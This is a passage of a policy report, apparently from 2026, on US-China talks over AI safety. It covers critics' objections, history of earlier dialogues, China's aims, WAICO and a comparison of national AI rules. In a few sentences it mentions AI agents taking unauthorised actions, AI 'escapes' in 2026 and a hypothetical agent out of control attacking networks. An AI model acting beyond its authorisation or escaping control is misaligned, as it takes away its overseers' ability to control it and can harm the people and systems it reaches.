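Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, came closest to rejecting talks outright. When Semafor asked senators about an AI channel after Trump's trip to Beijing in May, he said he did not see a path to one. He doubted that China was "a trustworthy partner" and thought talks would probably involve theft of intellectual property. Miles Yu, who directs the Hudson Institute's China Center, argued in The Washington Times (2025) that Xi uses summits as "weapons of narrative warfare" and that the hotlines and dialogues Beijing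 offers are "bait". He was writing about summits in general and did not discuss AI.

Michaela Dodge, a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, and Michael Hochberg, a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies, reject any agreement that limits AI. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026), they want the United States to go "as quickly as possible" and to deny its rivals the technology without asking for their cooperation.

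Other opponents put the American lead first. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, told a hearing that the country had to keep "a decisive lead in the AI race", according to the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*. When asked in May how to approach AI talks with China, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, talked about chips. With every chip sold to China, he said, "we are selling them a little Chinese hacker", as The Star's *US House foreign affairs chair warns AI sales to China* (2026) reported. The two men didn't rule out talks in these remarks, but they showed little interest in them.

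Some sceptics expect talks to have very little effect. Before the September summit, Stan (2026) pointed out in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that Trump and Xi had already discussed AI safety in May and signed nothing.

The argument does not follow party lines. Andy Kim, a Democrat and former diplomat, and James Lankford, a Republican, both told Semafor they were open to dialogue. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, and 16 colleagues went further and urged Trump to negotiate a formal agreement on developing, testing and using frontier models (the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*). A lawmaker can also want both talks and pressure. In September Kim joined Senators Chuck Schumer and Elizabeth Warren at a news conference calling for tighter chip controls, where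 Schumer accused Trump of having "negotiated away" the existing ones (Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026)).

### Lead first, talk later

Chris McGuire has worked out this position in the most detail. He led AI policy towards China on Biden's National Security Council, and before that worked on arms control with Russia at the State Department during Trump's first term. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he accepts that both countries would suffer if terrorists used AI to make a biological weapon, but he thinks the Chinese government worries more about falling behind. He expects it to refuse any limit that matters, or to sign one and ignore it, as long as it believes it can catch up and does not fear punishment for cheating.

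So McGuire wants to change what Beijing expects. Before the May summit, he estimated the American lead at eight months and thought Washington could extend it to 18 or 24 by stopping Chinese companies from buying American chips, renting them through the cloud or smuggling them. If Chinese leaders saw the gap widening, they would regard American models as a serious threat and might accept limits on their own models in exchange for limits on American ones. They would also be more likely to comply, because superior American AI would help Washington catch them cheating.

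McGuire would put off serious bargaining, but he would let a dialogue start in the meantime if it dealt only with safety and left out export controls.

That wait could be long. A lead measured in months can grow by at most one month each month, and only if Chinese developers make no progress. Extending the lead from eight months to 18 would take at least ten months, and extending it to 24 would take at least 16. If tighter controls halved the pace of Chinese progress, those waits would be 20 and 32 months.

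McGuire also says that AI models double in capability every four months. This is a loose measure, but at that rate American models would be almost six times as capable after ten months and 16 times as capable after 16 months. Serious negotiations might begin only after some of the dangers had arrived.

The lead might not last long either. *Xi Comes to Washington* (Harding, 2026), a paper from the conservative Heritage Foundation, cites analysts who think China's AI industry could overcome its shortage of computing power in 24 to 36 months.

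Nuclear history gives the plan mixed support. McGuire points out that Washington and Moscow reached no substantive nuclear agreement before the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, then signed two in 1963. The United States had far more nuclear weapons at the time, which fits his view. But its lead was greater in 1946, when it had the only atomic bombs and proposed putting atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union refused and tested its own bomb in 1949. The first agreement to limit long-range missiles came in 1972, after the Soviets had roughly caught up. A large lead can make the weaker side hurry to catch up, and it may make the stronger side less willing to bargain. McGuire's plan depends on a future president agreeing to give up part of a lead that the country had worked hard to build.

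In Townhall (2026), a conservative website, the AI policy advocate Mark Beall blamed the failure in Geneva on Washington's lack of leverage, but said that rapid progress in AI had since given it enough. He argued that a dangerous model from a Chinese company threatens Beijing as well as Washington, so the two governments can cooperate against it without trusting each other. He asked for a joint statement to include one sentence acknowledging the shared risk, and for each side to name an official.

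Beall has the stronger argument on agreements that small. Four months after he wrote, the two governments agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel while American chip controls remained in force. McGuire has the stronger argument on limits for frontier models, since Beijing has shown no sign of accepting such limits.

### Talks as a brake on the United States

Dodge and Hochberg suspect that Beijing wants AI agreements in order to slow America down. Their argument runs as follows:

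1. China is behind in the most advanced models and in the hardware that runs them.
2. American companies would mostly obey an agreed limit, because American law would enforce it. The Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not.
3. A shared limit would therefore hold back the United States while China caught up.

In their words, "Slowing everyone else down, while China tries to speed up, is its net advantage."

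Talks could lead to limits on AI. *AI Dialogue with China*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, gives two examples of past agreements that hurt the countries that kept them. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 restricted battleships. When Japan left the treaty system in 1934, the other members had planned their navies around limits Japan no longer accepted. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history. R Street still welcomes talks about shared concerns and crisis channels, but advises against signing any agreement.

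The best reply is that the present talks set no limits that anyone could cheat on. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) says the dialogue should remain "a modest, non-negotiated exchange of technical best practices". Dodge and Hochberg's objection does not apply to the present talks, because nothing in the September terms restricts what American companies may build, but it still applies to the Center for American Progress's proposal to slow frontier development, which would need the kind of limit they fear.

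Beijing's conduct also counts against their theory. When the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called for a coordinated slowdown in September, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun dismissed the American debate as "fear-mongering". Many in China saw the idea as an American attempt to stay ahead, according to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026), a Fortune article that ChinaTechNews reposted. A government that hoped to catch up during a general slowdown should have been more interested. Perhaps Beijing would prefer a rule that restrained only the Americans, but Washington would have no reason to sign one.

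Talks can cause delay even if they never produce a limit. An official may put off a tough decision because a meeting is coming up, then do the same before the next one. The United States held regular talks with China on economics and cybersecurity for more than a decade, and the record of those talks gives some idea of how often this happens.

### The economic and cyber dialogues

Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson began the Strategic Economic Dialogue with China in 2006. The Obama administration expanded it in 2009 into the Strategic and Economic Dialogue, which brought cabinet members and hundreds of officials together every year until 2016. American complaints changed little over the decade. American officials thought China undervalued its currency, subsidised its own companies and pressed foreign ones to hand over technology.

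The dialogue produced some results. In 2012 China agreed to let foreign firms own up to 49 percent of joint ventures in the securities business, up from a third. In 2013 it agreed to negotiate an investment treaty that would open every sector not on a list of exceptions, but the two governments never finished it. China's currency rose by roughly a third against the dollar between 2005 and 2013. The dialogue was only partly responsible, because the rise began before the first session and stopped for almost two years during the financial crisis. The talks achieved much less on subsidies and state-owned companies. Trump's first administration renamed the forum, held one session in July 2017 that ended without a joint statement, and turned to tariffs the following year.

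Talks have clearly delayed US action at least once. In April 2010 Treasury Secretary Timothy Geithner postponed a report that could have named China a currency manipulator, citing the coming round of high-level meetings, including the dialogue in May. When the Treasury published the report in July, it did not name China. Opponents of talks can cite the postponement, though supporters can reply that China had let its currency start rising again in June. A three-month delay mattered little to exchange rates, but if McGuire is right about the pace of AI, three months is most of the period in which a model's capability doubles.

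The cyber talks were shorter and more contentious. The two governments set up a working group in 2013. In May 2014 the Justice Department charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, and China suspended the group. In the summer of 2015 the Obama administration prepared sanctions on Chinese companies that had profited from hacking. Within weeks Xi sent a senior security official to Washington, and in September he and Obama promised that neither government would knowingly support the theft of trade secrets for commercial gain. Obama held back the sanctions. The two governments then held three meetings of a new dialogue on cybercrime by the end of 2016 and agreed on a hotline. Whether China kept the promise about trade secrets is a separate dispute.

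The economic record supports a mild version of the objection. American officials heard similar promises about industrial policy for ten years and took little action beyond the talks. The dialogue may not have been the main reason, since many American companies were making money in China and did not want a trade war. The cyber record supports McGuire's case better. The working group achieved little by itself, and Xi made his promise when sanctions looked close. But the Americans still needed someone to negotiate with once the threat had worked, which is a reason to keep a channel open while applying pressure.

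### Lending Beijing legitimacy

Yu argues that an American president who attends a summit on Beijing's terms helps the Communist Party stay in power. He describes Xi as weakened by a poor economy, high youth unemployment and public doubt. Chinese television can counter that doubt by showing an American president standing beside Xi, which suggests that the world respects him. Mao, Yu writes, used Richard Nixon's 1972 visit to hide the damage of the Cultural Revolution, and later leaders used American presidents to restore their standing after the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989.

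This objection is stronger for talks on AI because the party uses AI to watch and censor its citizens. Lucero explains in Project Syndicate's *Managing the Sino-American AI Race* that China's internet regulator requires language models' output to conform to "socialist values" and to the party's positions on sensitive subjects. America First Policy Institute's *Trump–Xi Summit Handshakes Will Not Erase the China Challenge* (2026) adds that the party extends its repression to other countries.

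Steven Kelly of the Institute for Security and Technology, who held meetings in Shanghai and Beijing on losing control of AI, replies in *Ahead of Beijing* that making common cause on risks neither country can manage alone "is not a concession". He is persuasive about working meetings, because engineers comparing tests give Chinese television very little to show. He is less persuasive about summits, where the pictures are part of what Xi gets. Even a summit can be worth the publicity it gives China. Nixon's visit, Yu's first example, also gave Washington a partner against the Soviet Union, but the AI talks of 2026 have brought the United States nothing comparable.

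Vague wording is a more practical danger. An American who signs a statement praising both countries' AI safety rules may end up praising Chinese censorship, unless the statement names the risks it covers. Lucero favours dialogue but says Washington should not harmonise its disinformation policies with China's.

### Officials who protect the dialogue

Officials who have spent months arranging a dialogue do not want it to collapse, and China has shown, as in 2014, that it will walk out when angry. To protect the talks, an official may advise against a sanction or an arms sale, or leave a prisoner's name out of a speech. Secretary of State Hillary Clinton was unusually open about such a trade-off in February 2009, when she said on her way to Beijing that pressing China on human rights could not interfere with work on the economy, climate and security.

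Harding wants Washington to judge stability by whether China stops coercing others rather than by whether the leaders keep meeting. Otherwise, he warns, a stable relationship may restrain only the United States. He notes that in September a White House review was still holding up more than $14 billion in arms for Taiwan. He also cites the administration's decision to lift some sanctions related to Hong Kong a few weeks after China released the pastor Ezra Jin in July. That month, he adds, Trump released intelligence meant to show that China had obtained the personal data of 220 million American voters, but by September he had announced no penalty. In an earlier Heritage paper, *The Trump–Xi Summit* (2026), Harding and Smith describe a concession from the 2025 Busan meeting, when Washington suspended for a year a rule extending export controls to affiliates of listed companies.

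These examples show American restraint, but not that AI talks caused it. Most came before the AI dialogue resumed, and the trade truce and China's control of rare earths are more likely explanations.

The administration has been willing to annoy Beijing over AI itself, even at awkward moments. On 23 April, three weeks before Trump travelled to Beijing, the White House accused China of "industrial-scale campaigns" to steal AI models, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Supports Trump Administration’s Actions to Stop China’s AI Theft* (2026). The new chip controls in November also came just before the Shenzhen meeting.

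So the objection has little force against the AI dialogue so far. It could become stronger, because AI is now on the same agenda as tariffs and rare earths, and American officials would value a working incident channel more than a promise to set one up. McGuire, MacCarthy and Schonander all want export controls kept off the agenda of the AI talks. That would help, although the same officials could still trade away the controls in the tariff talks.

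### Taiwan and the allies

Governments that are not part of the talks fear that Trump will bargain away their interests. Trump has called arms sales to Taiwan "a very good negotiating chip", as Harding notes. In May he said he had discussed the pending arms package with Xi, which Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *U.S.-China Summit Underlines Stalemate Between Washington and Beijing* (2026) calls an abrupt departure from longstanding policy. Harding and Smith report that Taiwanese officials worry about being "on the menu" when the two presidents meet. Yu believes that Japan, South Korea and the Philippines see even a friendly photograph as a sign that China can woo America away from them. If allies conclude that Washington might bargain over their security, they have less reason to take risks on its behalf.

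Supporters can answer that the published terms of the AI dialogue do not mention Taiwan and that American officials can brief allies before and after each session. Those safeguards are enough for a meeting about testing methods, but not for a summit, where Trump and Xi can discuss AI and arms sales to Taiwan in the same afternoon and no written agenda stops Trump from linking them.

But the tougher policy upsets allies too. Mast supports the Match Act, a bill to make countries such as Japan and the Netherlands follow American limits on selling chipmaking equipment to China. Roll Call reported that a Senate proposal with the same aim would put foreign companies under American controls if their own governments did not act. The Dutch government has objected on behalf of ASML, which makes chip-printing machines. Allies have reason to want a say in American policy on China, whether it involves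 talks or tighter export controls.

### Talks as theatre

The talks may not matter. If neither leader will accept limits on AI, officials can only agree to statements that require nothing of either country. Trump wrote on 14 September that the only guardrail the country needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Guo made his remark about fear-mongering the same day.

Sceptics most often cite the Geneva meeting. McGuire says that the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about chips. That is a little unfair, because the Chinese delegation also included officials from agencies that regulate AI. Lucero saw the meeting as a sign that both governments would keep paying "lip service to dialogue". He thought Beijing put politics first in official talks and that scholars and companies could do more through unofficial ones.

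The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) partly answers the sceptics by crediting the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons to "a year of grinding diplomacy". Meetings that look empty may therefore still help produce an agreement, but it is hard to know how much the Geneva session contributed to what the two presidents agreed in Lima. The sceptics are right about most of the record. They would be wrong about the incident channel if officials staffed it and used it to pass on a real warning, but neither government has announced that this has happened.

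Even talks held only for show may do harm. Singleton (2026), of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, wrote after the May summit that calmer trade relations might lull Washington "into treating a pause as progress". A dialogue on AI could have the same effect if officials took it as a reason to worry less about Chinese models or the security of American laboratories.

### The facts in dispute

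Opponents and advocates of talks often both want the United States to be safe from dangerous AI and from Chinese power. They disagree about what talks would lead to, and much of that disagreement is factual.

People disagree about how far American and Chinese interests overlap. Representative James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, says the Chinese Communist Party does not want rogue AI agents hacking its water authorities "any more than we do" (Robles and DiMolfetta (2026), in *Ongoing AI dialogue with China is necessary in coming Congress*). McGuire agrees that the two countries share some danger but thinks Beijing cares more about catching up. Dodge and Hochberg expect China to join an agreement only if it gains a comparative advantage. They assume that one side's gain must be the other's loss, which is often true of military power but not of preventing an accident that would harm both.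 Chinese regulators' response when a domestic model fails a dangerous-capability test would be better evidence of China's priorities than anything a delegation says.

Blumenthal and Singer also disagree about whether talks would leak sensitive information. Blumenthal expects theft, while Singer thinks the two sides can compare tests without revealing the sensitive parts. The answer depends on what engineers would have to disclose, and on whether China could get the same knowledge anyway from published research or by stealing it.

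Opponents are most confident in arguing that China would not keep its promises. Moolenaar said of the Busan trade deal that the Chinese often "don't live up to their commitments", Kharon reported. But Harding and Smith found in May that China had generally kept promises that were easy to check, such as suspending certain rules and buying soybeans, while lagging on others, such as stopping the flow of chemicals used to make fentanyl. After China promised in May to buy more American farm goods, its soybean purchases picked up only late in the summer, according to Harding. If this pattern holds for AI, China is more likely to keep a promise to answer a telephone than one about what happens inside a data centre, which is harder to check.

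## What the Chinese government wants from talks

The Chinese government has said much about how the world should govern AI but very little about what it wants from Washington. Three weeks before the September summit, Xiao Qian, the deputy head of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy in Beijing, wrote in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that Beijing had yet to publish a clear agenda for the dialogue. This left Americans to suggest many of the topics, according to Xiao. Outsiders have to piece together China's aims from speeches, press briefings and summit accounts.

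### Four aims

Chinese leaders' most frequent message on AI is that it must stay under human control. Xi said so in July 2026 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where he also called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response. He repeated the message about human control at the White House in September and in Shenzhen in November. American advocates of a slowdown could easily read too much into such statements. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) cites a speech to the World Economic Forum in January 2025, in which Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang said that a driver cannot accelerate with confidence unless the brakes work. MIRI, a Californian research institute, wants a halt to the most advanced AI, but Ding was recommending safety measures to people who intended to develop AI quickly. After the September summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie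 Feng, used the same image, saying that the two countries should "jointly install guardrails and brakes", according to the Washington Examiner's *China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI* (2026).

Beijing also wants the United Nations at the centre of AI governance. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the UN the "main channel" on 15 September and said no country or company could find effective solutions alone, according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). The UN suits China, which has a veto in the Security Council and good relations with many of the developing countries that form a majority in the General Assembly.

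The third aim concerns developing countries. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the Chinese government called for them to have a larger voice in AI governance and better access to the technology. China gives up little by taking this position. Its companies already release many of their best models for anyone to download, so wider access also brings them users.

China's fourth aim is to end American chip restrictions, which it says hold back its companies (The Business Times, *'Under human control'*, 2026). Chinese leaders usually make this complaint in general terms. In July Xi opposed "overstretching the national security concept", a phrase that *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) links to American blacklists and export controls. Xi told Trump at the White House that the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard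 against each other", according to the Chinese account quoted in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026).

Human control is the only one of the four that clearly fits within the terms the two governments announced in September. China agreed to the dialogue while the chip controls remained in force, so lifting them seems to be a standing demand but not, so far, a condition for talks.

### Safety as containment

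Many Chinese officials and commentators suspect that Americans use safety to keep China behind. Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to the state broadcaster, made this charge at length on 30 August in *Anthropic得了美国病* (2026), whose title means "Anthropic has caught the American disease". Most of the post attacks Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which China's industry ministry had accused of sending data about users' location and identity to remote servers without their consent. Yuyuan Tantian also criticised Washington for weakening an executive order on frontier models. An early version would have given the government access to a model for 90 days before release, but the final one allowed 30 and stressed that participation was voluntary. If the American government tolerates all this, Yuyuan Tantian concluded, its talk of "safety boundaries" is empty.

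The post also set conditions for the coming talks, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). Before any "substantive" discussion, Washington had to prove that American companies faced the same rules on safety, disclosure and audits. The two sides then had to agree where technological competition ended and genuine security threats began. The Center for American Progress saw an opening in that last phrase, but the phrase comes from a hostile passage. The post called American proposals for control "an attempt to make China accept an order partly defined by American companies".

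Chinese officials often use the account to signal their thinking, according to Bloomberg. But the post's conditions did not bind them. He Lifeng discussed AI with Bessent three weeks later, even though Washington had given no public proof of the kind the post demanded.

On 12 September, Amodei published a letter asking the United States and China to agree on a speed limit for AI. The next day, *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* (2026), an article in the state-run Beijing Daily, called the letter a Cold War script aimed at Chinese AI.

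Guo's remark about "fear-mongering" on 14 September was narrower in Chinese than in English. Legal Daily's *外交部：散播各种威胁叙事 只会干扰人工智能全球治理进程* (2026) reports that a journalist had asked about American companies calling China's AI a threat to the United States. Guo replied that "spreading all kinds of threat narratives", confrontation and vicious competition would only disrupt global governance of AI. Xinhua's English version, *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026), translated the phrase about threat narratives as "fear-mongering". It also described the remark as a response to Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk, who had all called for slower development that weekend. Guo had mainly objected to Americans describing China as a threat, but Western readers could conclude from the English version that China had dismissed the dangers of AI.

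The following day, a reporter asked Guo about the slowdown. He said the speed of AI made it more important to "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control". He neither accepted nor rejected a slower pace.

The suspicion has some basis. In May, Anthropic published a paper urging Washington to tighten chip controls, keep Chinese laboratories away from American models and promote American AI abroad, according to Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026). Amodei's September letter proposed the speed limit and again called for the US not to sell China advanced chips, *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* reported. A Chinese official could reasonably ask why China should join a slowdown proposed by someone who also wants to keep it behind.

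But the theory does not explain Trump's behaviour. If Washington were using safety to contain China, he would hardly have called fears about AI a hoax or promised that Amodei's letter would not stop American progress. Chinese commentators tend to treat the chip controls and the slowdown as one plan, but the controls are American government policy, while the slowdown was requested by companies and Trump turned them down.

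Chinese officials also fear American AI itself. Bloomberg reported that they worry someone could use Anthropic's Mythos model against China, and that they question why the company denies China access to it for ordinary purposes.

### Disagreement inside China

Xiao accepts much of the Chinese complaint about Washington but still wants the talks to succeed. She would start with the misuse of AI by terrorists, criminals and other groups outside any government's control, since neither country gains from it. The two governments could name kinds of critical infrastructure that deserve protection from AI-enabled cyberattacks, and draw up voluntary lists of unacceptable attacks. She also proposes a technical working group on failures of frontier models, which would meet regularly and compare testing methods. She thinks protecting children and helping workers whose jobs AI changes may be the politically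 easiest subjects.

In return, she asks Washington not to impose new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a session, warning that they would make progress harder. Washington imposed new chip controls just before the Shenzhen meeting.

Several other Chinese writers share her general view. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, her colleague Dong (2026) discussed a British report of 19 unauthorised actions by agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models. Xue Lan, another Tsinghua scholar, told Pekingnology, a newsletter on Chinese affairs, that China was no longer a latecomer to an industrial revolution and now had a responsibility to help find the way forward. In the business press, Yicai Global's *Fiercer China-US AI Rivalry Calls for Closer Cooperation* argued in November for cooperation on safety, crisis communication and technical standards.

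Wang Yiwei, a professor of international relations at Renmin University, sees American warnings about Chinese AI mainly as a sign of anxiety. In Huanqiu's *美前国防官员撰文炒作“中国AI威胁* (2026), he said China had broken an American monopoly by giving its models away. He compared Americans who warn about Chinese AI weapons to a thief shouting "stop thief", because the US military had used AI models in its war with Iran. Scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai similarly think Washington approves some chip sales to avoid losing the Chinese market, while still intending to stop China from catching up.

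Fear of AI and distrust of Americans can also go together. In a September post translated by Zhang (2026) in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, DeepSeek engineer Liu Shengyu wrote that AI might soon do his specialised programming work as well as he could. He expected a bad future if a few companies controlled the best systems, and said he had "no choice" but to take part in the race. These fears could have led him to support a slowdown, but he trusted neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, and thought the answer was to make the best AI cheap and open to everyone.

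Yuyuan Tantian itself changed its tone. On 1 October, a month after the attack on Anthropic, the account published a commentary based on conversations in the San Francisco Bay Area. CCTV News' *摘下中美AI合作“低垂的果实”* (2026) described the incident channel and keeping AI away from terrorists as "low-hanging fruit", because experts from both countries already agreed on them. Xiao told the account that both served China's interests. The commentary still complained that Western safety circles included few Chinese people and seldom discussed poorer countries, and it questioned whether other countries would accept global standards written without China.

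### Who speaks for China

Several Chinese bodies handle AI diplomacy. In *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, Lee (2026) roughly divides the domestic bureaucracy into agencies that want control over AI and agencies that want companies to adopt it fast, though she concedes that the two groups overlap. Lee works for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington group concerned with American technological leadership. The table combines her description with each body's role in diplomacy so far. The last column is a judgement about what each could add.

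| Body | Main work on AI | What it could add to talks |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign Ministry | States China's public position, works through the UN and led the Geneva delegation | Authority on diplomatic wording, but little technical knowledge |
| Commerce Ministry and He Lifeng's trade team | Handle tariffs and American export controls, and held the September exchange | Power to bargain, including over chips |
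| Cyberspace Administration | Regulates content, registers algorithms and assesses security | Knowledge of what Chinese companies must report |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and the state planning commission | Promote the use of AI across the economy | Influence over companies, but a strong interest in speed |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | Helped write ethics rules for research | Links to scientists who study extreme risks |
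| Ministry of State Security | Runs foreign intelligence and protects the party's rule | A view of threats, but few reasons to be open |

The scientists who worry most about extreme risks seem to have much less power than the security and industrial agencies, according to Lee. Xiao describes a wider "expertise-authority gap", in which companies and universities know the most about frontier models while governments make policy and manage crises. She thinks the two countries could begin by naming emergency contacts in the relevant agencies.

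The choice of delegation limits what a meeting can do. Bloomberg reported that in July Chinese officials were still asking about the agenda, partly so they could decide whom to send. Reuters' sources expected either He Lifeng or Ding Xuexiang to lead, according to Sputnik's *中美拟9月中旬举行首次AI安全高层会谈* (2026). Beijing sent He, its trade negotiator. Sending Ding, who oversees science policy and sits on the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's highest body, would have signaled that Beijing was treating AI as a subject of its own.

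A trade team can agree to set up a telephone line, but China would need to send people from the Cyberspace Administration or the laboratories to decide which model failures should prompt a call. If those people attend the next session, Beijing probably wants to settle details. A delegation of only diplomats would suggest a repeat of the Geneva talks.

### The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization

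China is also building its own forum. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries from Asia, Africa, Latin America and Europe signed an agreement to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to Huanqiu. The United States was not among them. Huanqiu described the signing as important progress at one stage of the project, so it did not mean that the organisation was fully operating.

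Premier Li Qiang had proposed WAICO a year earlier, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. Chinese officials said then that it would help countries work together on innovation, narrow the gap between countries with and without AI, and coordinate rules and technical standards. The main attraction for poorer members is probably help with technology and training, while China gets a chance to shape standards in a body where the United States has no vote. According to Xiao, some people in Washington see WAICO as a response to Pax Silica, the American-led group on AI supply chains.

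WAICO hardly competes with the bilateral dialogue on incidents. If an American company lost control of an agent that then attacked Chinese networks, Beijing would need to reach Washington quickly, and 29 other governments could do little to help.

US-China talks and WAICO could become rival venues for setting standards. Yuyuan Tantian wants the United States and China to define a "major risk" together, and also wants more countries to have a say. If the two governments agreed on a definition, Beijing could take it to WAICO with the backing of both leading AI powers. If they failed, Beijing could settle on its own version with WAICO's other members. Having that alternative may make Chinese negotiators less willing to compromise.

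### Sincere concern or positioning

One reading of the evidence is that Chinese leaders are worried about AI and want American help managing it. Paul Triolo of the advisory firm DGA told Fortune that Xi wanted a serious dialogue on the safety of frontier models, and that Chinese safety researchers were very concerned about cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. According to Thorbecke, the research group Concordia AI found that Chinese researchers published about 60 percent more papers on frontier safety in April 2026 than in June 2025.

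On the other reading, Beijing talks about safety because it wants to look responsible, win over developing countries and weaken the case for chip controls. The phrases it uses most commit it to nothing, and it has demanded little openness from its own industry. Concordia found that only five of China's ten leading model developers had published safety test results with any release in the past year.

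Much of what Beijing has done fits both readings. China did not cancel the Shenzhen meeting over the new chip controls, although it had walked out of the cyber talks in 2014. A worried government would want to keep talking, but so would one that valued the trade truce and the publicity. Yuyuan Tantian has also called for consequences when a government fails to report an incident. This would burden China less than it seems to, because most of the known escapes in 2026 involved American models, so a strict reporting rule would at first have affected mainly American companies.

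The readings predict different behavior when safety conflicts with the Chinese government's other interests. A government worried about safety would report an embarrassing failure at a Chinese laboratory, make its developers publish their test results, and keep the incident channel open during a dispute over chips. A government that mainly wanted a better position would focus on WAICO and joint statements, and would close the channel when it wanted to punish Washington. By early December 2026, there was no public sign that China had reported such a laboratory failure.

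Lee's account suggests that the Chinese government's concern about AI may be sincere but focused on political security. In September, Minister of State Security Chen Yixin published an essay on six kinds of AI risk and put political security first. He feared that hostile forces would use fake audio and video to divide society, and that a convincing fabrication about a senior leader could cause unrest. He called for stronger party leadership, tighter control of data and more Chinese technology, but not for slower development. Lee also asks whose control Xi means when he says that AI must stay under human control.

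The Communist Party's fear of losing control explains China's conduct better than either simple reading. It gives the party good reason to cooperate against terrorists and runaway AI agents, and equally good reason to refuse limits that would leave China dependent on American technology. The party would also try to add political issues to the agenda. Even Xiao's list of shared problems includes coordinated responses to AI-generated disinformation, a category that in China can cover criticism of the government.

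## Whether the two countries see the same risks and write similar rules

If Chinese officials mainly fear political unrest and American officials mainly fear engineered viruses, a dialogue on "AI risks" may produce two separate lists of concerns, as it did in Geneva. Diplomats' speeches are weak evidence of what either government fears, because they are partly meant for foreigners. Domestic laws, technical standards and company documents are better evidence.

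### What 44 documents had in common

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, compared 44 such documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, in their original languages. They included regulations, standards, company white papers and the reports that developers publish with new models. They left out international declarations and think-tank reports because they wanted to know what each country says at home. All the documents were official national policy or company documents, except two draft Chinese AI laws written by scholars.

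The researchers went through each document line by line and marked 430 passages, 241 Chinese and 189 American. They sorted the passages by risk or governance method, then graded how far the two countries agreed on each. "Strong" meant that most or all of the material agreed, "moderate" meant some agreement with important differences, and "weak" meant that most of the evidence pointed to different understandings or priorities.

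| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little transparency for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity; bias; failure in unusual conditions; systems nobody can explain | Testing models, including by attacking them; outside audits; licensing and registration; watermarks |
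| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure of information; liability; controls on inputs; pilot schemes |

The strong grade for transparency is consistent with the weak one for disclosure. Transparency here is the aim that users can find out what kind of system they are dealing with and how it works. Disclosure is a tool of government, and two countries can share the aim while imposing quite different duties on companies.

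The moderate grade for dangerous capabilities does not show the difference that matters most for the talks. Under Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the concern was how much a model would add to what someone could already do with the internet, for instance in making a biological weapon. Researchers call this extra help "uplift". The closest Chinese equivalent that Siddiqui and colleagues found was a set of tests covering hazardous chemicals, among other things, from the state-linked China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. The academy classed hazardous chemicals under "content security", alongside gambling and pornography. Its testers checked whether a model produced forbidden material, which gives little indication of whether the material would help anyone build a weapon.

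### How far to trust the grades

The researchers collected the documents in April 2024 and finished their analysis that June, before most of the current rules existed. Two of them graded each case separately and settled disagreements by discussion, but they did not calculate how often they agreed at first. Another team might put some subjects in a different row.

The two samples also draw on different kinds of sources. Of the 189 American passages, 161 (85 percent) came from executive-branch documents, especially Biden's order. Company documents supplied nearly half the Chinese passages but 12 percent of the American ones. To some extent, the study therefore compares Chinese companies with the Biden White House.

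Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025, which weakens some of the grades more than others. The American evidence on transparency and reliability came mainly from a voluntary framework by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, and did not depend on the order. The grades for dangerous capabilities, testing and registration relied heavily on Biden's order. Those subjects are the most relevant to the new dialogue, and comparing the rules that apply now is safer for them.

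### How a Chinese chatbot reaches the public

China's basic rules for generative AI took effect in August 2023. A company that wants to launch a general chatbot goes through roughly these steps:

1. It works out whether it has to file. The duty falls on services for the public in China that could shape opinion or mobilise people, which includes almost any general chatbot. A company using a model only for its own staff is exempt, and an app built on somebody else's filed model needs only a simpler local registration.
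2. It checks samples of its training data against a list of 31 safety risks.
3. It tests the model's answers. According to a compliance guide from Tech Jacks Solutions, at least 90 percent of the answers to 1,000 test questions must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a second set of 300 questions that it should not answer. A third set contains questions it should answer, so that a developer cannot pass by making the model refuse everything.
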